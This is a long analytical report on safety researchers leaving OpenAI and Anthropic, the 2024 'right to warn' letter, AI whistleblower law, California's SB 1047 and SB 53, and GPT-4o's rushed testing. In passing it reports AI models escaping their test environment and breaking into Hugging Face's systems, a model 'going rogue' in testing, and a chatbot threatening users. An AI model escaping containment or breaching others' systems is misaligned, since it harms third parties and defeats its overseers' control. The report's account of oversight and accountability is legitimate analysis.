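Leike and Sutskever ran the same team and left in the same week, but their public messages were nearly opposite. Sutskever wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). Six months earlier, he had written the memo against Altman and voted to dismiss him. He had also said that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI", according to the journalist Karen Hao, whose reporting Nolan cites in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025). The memo and the vote are not in doubt, but this remark is secondhand.

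After the staff revolt he posted that he "deeply regretted" his part in the firing. He probably meant the process and its consequences, since he testified in 2025 that he had learned nothing after the firing to change his view of Altman.

His reported non-disparagement agreement and his $4 billion in vested shares would explain why he did not criticise the company, but not why he complimented it, since a promise not to disparage an employer does not require anyone to praise it.

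Sutskever may simply not have wanted to hurt OpenAI. He had signed the letter calling for Altman's return for that reason, and a public attack by its chief scientist could have done serious damage to colleagues he liked. He was also about to start his own company and did not need a fight. Another possibility is that he thought Altman unfit but still expected OpenAI to do well because other people also make decisions there. That is less plausible, since he had objected precisely to Altman being in charge of AGI.

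The founding of that company, Safe Superintelligence, is a further reason to discount the farewell. Someone sure that OpenAI would build safe AGI would have had less reason to leave and try to build it elsewhere.

Sutskever's post is very weak evidence of what he believed, and his testimony is much better evidence. A well-paid insider would probably write a friendly farewell whether or not they were worried, so other polite departures also give readers little reason to feel reassured or to suspect a coded warning.

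### Kokotajlo, Saunders and Brundage

Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, told Vox that he had joined hoping the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and left because he "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". The most specific evidence he offered for this distrust was Microsoft's unapproved test in India.

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI on 15 February 2024 after three years there, most recently on the Superalignment team. He posted a note about his work, and when people asked why he had quit, he answered "no comment". The exit contract, with its secret ban on criticism, was still in force, and outsiders could not tell from his silence whether he was unhappy with the company. In September he told the Senate subcommittee that had questioned Altman sixteen months earlier that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible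 decisions about AGI on its own.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), Saunders called it plausible that someone could build AGI in as little as three years, and warned that it could carry out cyberattacks or help to create new biological weapons. He said that OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for such dangers but had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor", and that it might miss a dangerous capability in future. Altman had told the same subcommittee that OpenAI tested extensively before release. Saunders didn't name a release that OpenAI had rushed, so his testimony is in tension with Altman's but doesn't flatly contradict it.

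He was much more specific about security. For long periods, he testified, weaknesses in OpenAI's systems would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers" get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He contrasted this with OpenAI's public claim to take security seriously. His account deserves weight because it is firsthand and concrete, and hundreds of people were in a position to contradict it. He did not give dates, and he expected OpenAI to answer that it was improving, which may have been true by the time he spoke.

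Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024 on better terms. His role concerned how well the company and the world were preparing for AGI. He wrote in a post that he thought he could be more effective outside OpenAI. The company disbanded his team and moved its members to other teams. Readers focused on his remark that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" and that the rest of the world wasn't either.

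Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his statement that the company was not ready. He added that being ready now was a different question from being on track to be ready in time, though he thought the remaining gaps were large enough that he would spend the rest of his career on AI policy. If he was right about the leaders, they privately shared his assessment. OpenAI had also said something close to it in public in 2023, when it admitted that it could not yet control a superintelligent AI, so his statement does not seem to have exposed something the company was hiding.

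### Rosie Campbell on the witness stand

Rosie Campbell worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, ending on Brundage's team. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that in her farewell she named the end of the team and Brundage's departure among her reasons for leaving. She and Steven Adler were among the 12 former employees who tried in 2025 to file a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. They put their names to it while many of their former colleagues still held equity that Musk's lawsuit could have damaged.

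Musk's lawyers called Campbell to testify on 7 May 2026. Piedmont Exedra reported that she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more focused on products. She said that after Altman's return, the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced. At the end of 2024 OpenAI offered members of her team other jobs, but she saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. About half the team left, according to a Business Insider account that Sarkari Forms reposted as *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. She told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work.

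Campbell is a good witness to the closure of her own team. Her testimony supports the claim that OpenAI closed groups devoted to long-term risks, but it doesn't show that OpenAI released a dangerous product or that no one took over the work.

On cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked whether she understood that developing AI takes enormous amounts of computing power, such as Microsoft supplied. She conceded that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Her answer helped Musk's case because it made the Microsoft deal look optional. But it is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint. If research on controlling powerful AI needs a fifth of a leading company's chips, someone has to pay for them, and OpenAI paid mainly with Microsoft's money.

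Campbell also acknowledged that she had signed the staff letter demanding Altman's reinstatement. She said she had expected OpenAI to fall apart without him and its employees to end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. At least two signatories, Campbell and Sutskever, had serious doubts about how OpenAI was run but signed because the alternative looked worse. The letter's 700 signatures are therefore weaker evidence of confidence in Altman than they appear.

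She also said that xAI, owned by Elon Musk, whose lawyers had called her to testify, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI. Witnesses seldom volunteer a point against their own side unless they believe it. The comment also shows that she was judging OpenAI against its mission and did not think it was the worst company in the industry.

### Departures in 2026

In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people publicly quit OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned in a *New York Times* essay over the introduction of ads in ChatGPT. She compared the company's course to Facebook's and worried about what it might do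 with the intimate things users had told the chatbot. Her objections were about privacy and commerce, and Sharma's letter made no specific charge against Anthropic's safeguards, though press accounts tend to list such exits together.

Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 after three years of research into training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. His resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

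Unusually, people who still worked at Anthropic agreed with Coxon in public. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, as writing that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". These posts partly weaken the objection that only disaffected people speak out, because Hubinger and Marks still held senior safety jobs and had more to lose than Coxon did by annoying their employer.

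On 2 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that three of OpenAI's alignment and safety researchers had left. OpenAI said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information in breach of its policies, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until he left that July, replied that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that OpenAI needed to say what kind of information could justify such a drastic step. Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell an ordinary security dismissal from a punishment for raising concerns.

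The next day David Robinson explained in *The Atlantic* why he had quit OpenAI. In three and a half years there, he had led the writing of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). He blamed the culture and thought another rule would not fix it. He called for safeguards like those at a nuclear plant (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

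Robinson is probably the best-placed critic of OpenAI's safeguards so far, since he helped to write them. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that the inevitable errors do more harm as models become more capable. He cited the company's failure to stop a model from going rogue during testing, but did not accuse it of breaking the framework. Trial and error fairly describes the feedback loop that Altman and Brockman recommended in 2024, so Robinson and OpenAI disagree mainly about how long that method remains safe.

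He also wrote, "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices." This praise makes the essay more credible, because someone seeking revenge would have been unlikely to include it.

Some Chinese and American readers were unimpressed and proposed that everyone who resigns on grounds of conscience should disclose how much equity they hold and how much they have sold. The request is reasonable, but the answers would be harder to interpret than the cynics assume. Critics who still hold shares are risking money by speaking, and while the removal of that risk might explain why others waited until they had sold, it does not make their criticism false.

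### How dangerous, and how careful

Departing researchers said frightening things about the size of the danger, but their employers had already said most of them. Saunders's estimate of three years to AGI is no more alarming than OpenAI's 2023 announcement that superintelligence, a more advanced technology, could arrive within the decade. Coxon warned that some developers thought AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, but OpenAI had already named extinction as a possible result in the same announcement.

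Probability estimates are scarcer. Saunders gave the Senate a date but no probability. The clearest figure comes from Hubinger, who did not resign. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If Marks is right, company leaders are not privately less worried than the researchers who resign, but he was describing other people's views and gave no count.

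Hubinger's estimate is high but not far out of line with those of other researchers. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's figure is more pessimistic because it covers only ten years, while the survey questions, as Nolan reports them, had no deadline.

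People who share an estimate like this can still have reason to make different choices about resigning. An executive and a researcher might both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the industry carries on as it is. The executive thinks that if their company stopped, a less careful rival would take the lead and the risk would rise to 12%, so the executive should stay. The researcher thinks that their company is speeding everyone else up and that the risk would fall to 8% without it, so the researcher should leave. Coxon and Hubinger seem to have been in roughly this position, since they agreed about the danger and about Anthropic's lack of a plan.

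The public disagreement is therefore mainly about whether the companies' precautions are adequate, and whether they can justify racing on the grounds that someone worse would otherwise win. The leaders have moved some way towards their critics. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's posts. That same week, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August. An executive can consistently call for a collective slowdown while refusing to slow down alone, but Coxon had resigned over that refusal.

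## The 2024 "right to warn" letter and the dispute over outside oversight

On 4 June 2024, eighteen days after Leike posted his complaint about OpenAI's safety culture, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff take warnings about risk to people outside the company. The letter was about who should be free to report wrongdoing at these companies, and to whom, and it gave almost no examples of such wrongdoing.

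### Who signed

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked there. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and four still worked there.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, although the company had dropped its threat to vested equity twelve days earlier. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*, Hilton said OpenAI deserved credit for the change, but that employees might still fear "being fired and sued for damages". The four were a tiny share of a company that had about 770 employees the previous November, but that kind of fear would keep the number low even if many others agreed with the letter.

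Nanda was the only person to sign by name while still working at one of the companies. According to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, he still leads a research team at DeepMind. That is mildly reassuring about Google but is little evidence about OpenAI, whose contracts had prompted the letter.

Kokotajlo and Ziegler organised the letter, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. Three of the best-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

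### What they claimed and what they asked for

The signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. They noted that the companies had already acknowledged these risks, so they were not accusing anyone of hiding how dangerous AI might be.

The signatories wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protections work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with the public. Because the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, the signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. They also did not think that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would fix this, which reads like a comment on OpenAI's nonprofit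 board. They argued that employees were therefore among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves.

They asked the companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
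2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for staff and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let people raise concerns with those same bodies and with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risk after other processes have failed.

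The fourth principle was the hardest for companies to accept. The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, people should try it before going public. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee may think managers ignored a good warning when the managers think they considered a bad one and rejected it. Some confidential information about risk is also dangerous to publish, such as an unfixed security hole or a reliable way to get a model to help with a weapon. Companies would have found it much harder to refuse a version that covered only disclosures to regulators and a named independent body.

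### Why the law did not cover them

American whistleblower protection comes from many separate laws, most of which protect people who report that somebody has broken a law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that federal employees may also report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Employees of private companies have no such general right. Most states also protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

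Suppose that in 2024 an engineer learned that her company was about to release a model without testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. No American law required that test. If she told a federal agency, she would be reporting something legal, and the company could probably fire her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. She would have more legal protection if the company had told investors that it had run the test, because misleading investors can be illegal, but that protection would have little to do with the danger of the pathogen.

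In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and warned the government.

### Did they have anything specific to report?

Critics noted that the signatories alleged little. Platformer complained that people who sign such letters don't connect their worries to their companies' products and decisions, and say surprisingly little about what safe development would look like. Its columnist acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges seemed thin.

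That excuse is hard to assess, because someone with nothing to report could offer it too. It also can't be the whole explanation, since Kokotajlo told the *New York Times* about Microsoft's test in India in an article published the same day as the letter. The signatories' later disclosures are a better check.

In their August 2024 *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) listed, among other things, the India test, the Bing chatbot's threats to users, and a major security breach at a company that claimed to have "strict internal security controls". They also wrote that OpenAI had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns, and linked to an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former Superalignment researcher who, according to Platformer, was reportedly fired for leaking. The next month Saunders told the Senate about weaknesses that would have let engineers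 steal OpenAI's models.

The signatories knew of specific failures, and Microsoft has confirmed one of them. But newspapers had already reported most of the items on the August list, and Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that none had caused catastrophic harm because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system. The disclosures since June 2024 are evidence of carelessness. Nothing in them suggests that the signatories knew of a secret disaster, although Saunders and Kokotajlo were still bound by confidentiality agreements and may know more.

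The lack of allegations weakens the signatories' picture of OpenAI more than it weakens their four requests. Lessig compared a right to warn with school fire alarms, which schools can justify having without pointing to a fire. The comparison works less well for reports to the press, because a mistaken disclosure can permanently expose a trade secret, while a false fire alarm only interrupts lessons for a few minutes. It works better for confidential reports to a regulator, where mistakes do less harm.

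### What OpenAI and Google replied

OpenAI told reporters that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company also mentioned its anonymous "integrity hotline", which had existed since April, and its Safety and Security Committee, which was about a week old.

The signatories had asked for a way to raise concerns with regulators and independent experts. OpenAI instead offered a company hotline and a committee of its own directors and safety staff. Altman sat on that committee, so it would not have reassured an employee with a complaint about him.

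Google did not respond to reporters' requests for comment, according to AIWI. It also had less to defend, since the exit contracts that prompted the letter were OpenAI's.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

One legal route did not require proof that AI was dangerous. Rules enforced by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, restrict agreements that discourage people from taking concerns to regulators, so OpenAI's contracts could themselves be illegal.

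In June 2024 one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC. On 1 July they sent a letter to the SEC's chair, which the press obtained through Senator Chuck Grassley's office. *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (Reuters, 2024) quotes them asking the commissioners to "immediately approve an investigation". Their lawyers called OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements illegal in the press release *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, 2024).

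The exit contract that Vox published supports part of this. It did not forbid former employees from reporting to the SEC, but it made them give up any payment for doing so, which the SEC's whistleblower programme relies on to persuade people to come forward. Grassley made this point when he spoke of a "chilling effect" on the right to speak up "and receive due compensation", as Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported. The complaint also covered employment and severance agreements, which may have been stricter.

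On 1 August Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be "stifling" employees who wanted to make protected disclosures. According to AIWI, he asked for details of any SEC investigation and the number of employees who had requested permission to give information to federal authorities.

The outcome of the SEC complaint is not publicly known. The whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded, but The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* could not establish whether it had opened an investigation, and AIWI reports that nobody has publicly disclosed any action since. The SEC usually keeps its inquiries confidential, so the complaint may have been dropped or may have led to private talks. OpenAI had already abandoned the worst terms of its exit contract before the complaint was filed, which gave the SEC less reason to hurry.

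### OpenAI's support for regulation in general

The signatories wanted a right to warn "so long as there is no effective government oversight" of AI companies. Altman had asked the Senate for government oversight in 2023, proposing licences for the most capable models. OpenAI was less supportive of the bills that legislators were writing.

In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the European Union's draft AI Act. *Time* published the paper in June 2023. In it, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, though people could use it for high-risk purposes. The Act put much heavier duties on high-risk systems.

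The paper is the only private document in this part of the story, and it does not contradict Altman's testimony, because OpenAI could consistently think that GPT-3, a model from 2020, fell well below the line for a licence. But it shows that eight months before Altman publicly requested strict rules for more powerful products, OpenAI had privately lobbied for lighter treatment of one it was selling. Within ten days of the hearing, European lawmakers criticised Altman for threatening to leave the EU over the Act, though OpenAI stayed.

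The dispute over California's Senate Bill 1047 was public. According to Saunders and Kokotajlo, the 2024 bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety and security protocol, and it would have protected employees who warned the state's attorney general about an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies could also have faced penalties for misleading the public in a way that led to harm or an imminent threat to safety.

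OpenAI publicly opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that it would hurt innovation and that Congress should deal with the risks. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* reports that OpenAI also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California".

Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, and that OpenAI had made similar threats about Europe without carrying them out. The first point answers the worry about companies incorporating elsewhere. A company could still avoid the bill by not releasing a model to Californians, but few companies would give up a market of that size to avoid publishing a safety plan.

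The two sides disagreed about whether Congress would act. A separate California law would have added paperwork for little benefit if Congress had been about to pass a good one. Saunders and Kokotajlo thought Congress would not act, and that a federal law could override California's if it did. So far they have been right about Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, and two years later the White House was still relying on voluntary commitments that President Trump called "morally binding", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

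### Does opposing a bill contradict supporting regulation?

Opposing a particular bill does not by itself contradict support for regulation, because someone can want regulation and still think a bill is badly drafted. Saunders and Kokotajlo tried to show a contradiction by quoting Altman's 2015 email to Musk, in which he promised that their future lab would "aggressively support all regulation". Taken literally, that rules out opposing any bill. But Altman wrote it to a possible donor before OpenAI existed, so the word "all" should not be taken literally.

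Their better argument was that OpenAI and its competitors had already agreed to most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul. Altman's proposed licences would also have been stricter than anything in the bill, because a licensing agency can refuse permission. To support licensing and still oppose the bill, OpenAI needed an objection specific to the bill. Its preference for federal rules is a reasonable one, though it is also convenient for a company that expects Congress to do nothing.

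Anthropic had concerns about the same bill. According to Saunders and Kokotajlo, it requested specific changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance. One would expect this from a company that wanted regulation but disliked a draft. Both men had a grievance against OpenAI, and AIWI reports that Saunders now works at Anthropic, but they also said they disagreed with some of Anthropic's changes.

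An outsider can infer very little about a company's sincerity from its opposition to one bill, but more from its opposition to several. Suppose a company that sincerely wants regulation still opposes half of all bills, while one that only wants to appear in favour opposes 95%. An outsider who starts at even odds should put the chance of insincerity at about 66% after one opposed bill and 87% after three. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had opposed roughly three, counting the EU Act, California's SB 1047 and its successor, SB 53. The probability should be lower than 87%, because a dislike of state laws could explain both Californian cases, and OpenAI's paper on the EU Act proposed changes without opposing the whole Act.

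OpenAI's conduct in the fight over SB 53 also drew criticism from inside the company. In October 2025 a staff member of Encode, a nonprofit with three employees that had worked on the bill, accused OpenAI of using its legal battle with Musk as a pretext to intimidate critics. OpenAI had implied that Musk was secretly funding Encode, Fortune (2025) reported. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and added that he might be risking his whole career by writing it. That he worried about his career suggests that even a senior employee did not take the freedom to criticise for granted, a year and a half after OpenAI had renounced its exit contracts. (He kept his job until the following July.)

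### OpenAI changes sides on SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and requires their larger developers to take safety measures and publish transparency reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws.

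California's disclosure rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, so in August 2026 OpenAI proposed that the state extend the law to models still in training or testing and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI was the first major AI company to call for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

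The request was obviously useful to OpenAI. It came weeks after an embarrassing failure, and the new duty would also have bound Anthropic and Meta, which had just disclosed similar escapes. OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, which roughly described what had just happened. Still, a company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for something vaguer. This proposal would have given the government access to the most secret stage of OpenAI's work, and it is the best evidence so far that the company's support for regulation is sincere.

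OpenAI's own disclosures in the same weeks were less impressive. Constantin writes that OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face incident itself, but Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, writes that it did so only after Hugging Face had announced a breach. Both may be right if Hugging Face reported the break-in and OpenAI then identified its own model as the cause. Koch also writes that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about another incident, involving a German-language wiki, until outside investigators found it. That story broke on 4 September, so OpenAI may well have known about the incident when it asked for the stricter law. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

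The letter's signatories claimed in 2024 that AI companies held important information about risk and did not have to share it. That was still true in the summer of 2026, even in the state with the first law on the subject.

### Company policies and the October dismissals

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and expanded it in January 2026. It forbids retaliation against employees who raise concerns and confirms their right to report to agencies such as the SEC. AIWI doubts that the promise is legally binding and finds it unclear how independent the process is from the company's lawyers and executives.

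That is still more than most companies offer. AIWI cites an index published in January 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in which OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic had promised to publish its own. The index also scored companies on whether they had made clear that their contracts do not stop staff from reporting safety problems. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got 0. These written commitments are useful, but the scores do not measure how companies treat staff who complain.

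In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation.

On 2 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak wrote that OpenAI dismissed him over the way he communicated with METR, an independent nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He had been a point of contact for METR and said that talking to it was his job. Balesni said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third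 party safety organizations". Wang's case seems to have had little to do with outsiders. By her account, a technical error by OpenAI left her with access to an executive's email, which she opened by accident and reported within minutes.

OpenAI had accused the three of mishandling sensitive information. It replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), but did not say what the researchers had disclosed. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a rule about sensitive information while doing honest safety work with an outside evaluator.

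The timing made the case look worse. On 12 September Altman had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. About two weeks later Brockman signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and Koch says the dismissals followed within two days. In 2024 the signatories had wanted staff to be able to take concerns to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise". METR is such an organisation, and OpenAI had invited it in. But until OpenAI explains what Korbak did wrong, its other employees can't know which conversations with METR are safe. The three researchers say the way OpenAI has talked about their dismissals has already discouraged discussion inside the company.

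### What the new laws protect

Whistleblower laws would probably not have helped Korbak or Balesni much, since both say they were doing their jobs and not reporting a danger to the authorities. Lawmakers have tried two remedies for people who do want to report a danger.

One approach is to make dangerous conduct illegal, so that laws protecting people who report violations apply to it. SB 53 does some of this, since an employee who reports that a developer skipped a required safety measure is reporting a breach of the law. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and it extends the EU's existing whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. Reports under the directive are confidential, so outsiders would not necessarily hear of them.

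The other remedy is to protect warnings about danger even when nobody has broken a law. SB 53 includes a narrow version. Sayidali and colleagues object that it protects safety warnings only when they concern catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted the Hugging Face break-in would have struggled to meet that test. Legislators also used late amendments to narrow the group of employees it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

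The closest thing to a court test in California is a lawsuit against Musk's company xAI by a former engineer named Kim. He alleges that he repeatedly warned its leaders that its chatbot, Grok, lacked safeguards against misinformation and weapons-related answers. He says that xAI dismissed him days before he was due to present his safety recommendations, and that he lost equity as a result. According to Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw's *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, the case depends on whether the dismissal violated the state's whistleblower protections. Kim's claims are one side's allegations, but if he proves them they will be awkward for Musk, who sued OpenAI for neglecting its mission.

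The broadest proposal is Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties. LawAI, a legal research institute, traces it to the controversy over OpenAI's exit contracts. The bill would give employees of AI companies roughly the same right as federal employees to report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security without having to identify a broken law. It would also make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against such reports and let employees take retaliation claims to court instead of private arbitration, with double back pay if they win.

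Under this standard, a warning about the Hugging Face break-in would have had a reasonable chance of protection. A report about the India test might not have, because a chatbot being rude to users is hardly a substantial danger. Much of what the 2024 signatories knew similarly concerned skipped reviews that had led to little harm. In such cases, a rule requiring the reviews helps more than a right to report danger.

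In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By late August the amendment was still only a proposal.

### Taking the argument to court

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees, including Hilton and Kokotajlo, who had signed the letter, asked a judge for permission to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. All 12 gave their names, whereas six of the letter's 13 signatories had stayed anonymous. By then, OpenAI had promised not to take away former employees' equity.

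The brief gave them no legal protection, and the judge rejected it because it made factual assertions. People who are not parties to a case can usually offer a court only arguments, unless one of the parties calls them as witnesses. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, one of the 12, to testify.

On 15 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). OpenAI will contest the allegations. They concern what people at OpenAI knew compared with what they told the public, and if the case reaches discovery, the state can demand the documents that would settle them.

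## GPT-4o: release testing, user harm and the wrongful-death suits

Families of ChatGPT users had been accusing OpenAI of inadequate safeguards for more than a year before Bonta sued. They are suing over deaths and mental breakdowns, and their best-known case concerns GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT until August 2025. Warnings about a chatbot's effect on its users are easier to check against events than warnings about extinction, which nobody can check yet.

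### The tests before launch

OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. In July the *Washington Post* reported that staff had squeezed the model's safety evaluations into a single week. GPT-4o was the first big test of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter said that safety staff had felt pressure to meet a date set by the company's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

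OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. An anonymous member of the team that ran the tests gave a better defence. He said a week was enough for the tests because the team had rehearsed and lined up human evaluators in several cities. He had also agreed with Murati and other leaders in April that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. But he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed", and said the team told itself afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

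That October, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account from anonymous sources in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*. Teams had nine days to test the model and worked 20 hours or more a day. They pleaded with Murati for more time. She had delayed earlier launches for them, but this time she said the date could not move. The tests were not entirely finished or verified at launch, although the preliminary finding was that the model was safe.

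According to one source, a safety researcher later found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed OpenAI's threshold for "high" risk in persuasion, meaning its ability to change people's views or get them to do things. OpenAI had rated it "medium" and promised not to release a model rated "high". If the researcher was right, OpenAI had released a model its own rules prohibited, apparently without knowing it. OpenAI blamed the higher rating on a flaw in the later tests. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell who was right.

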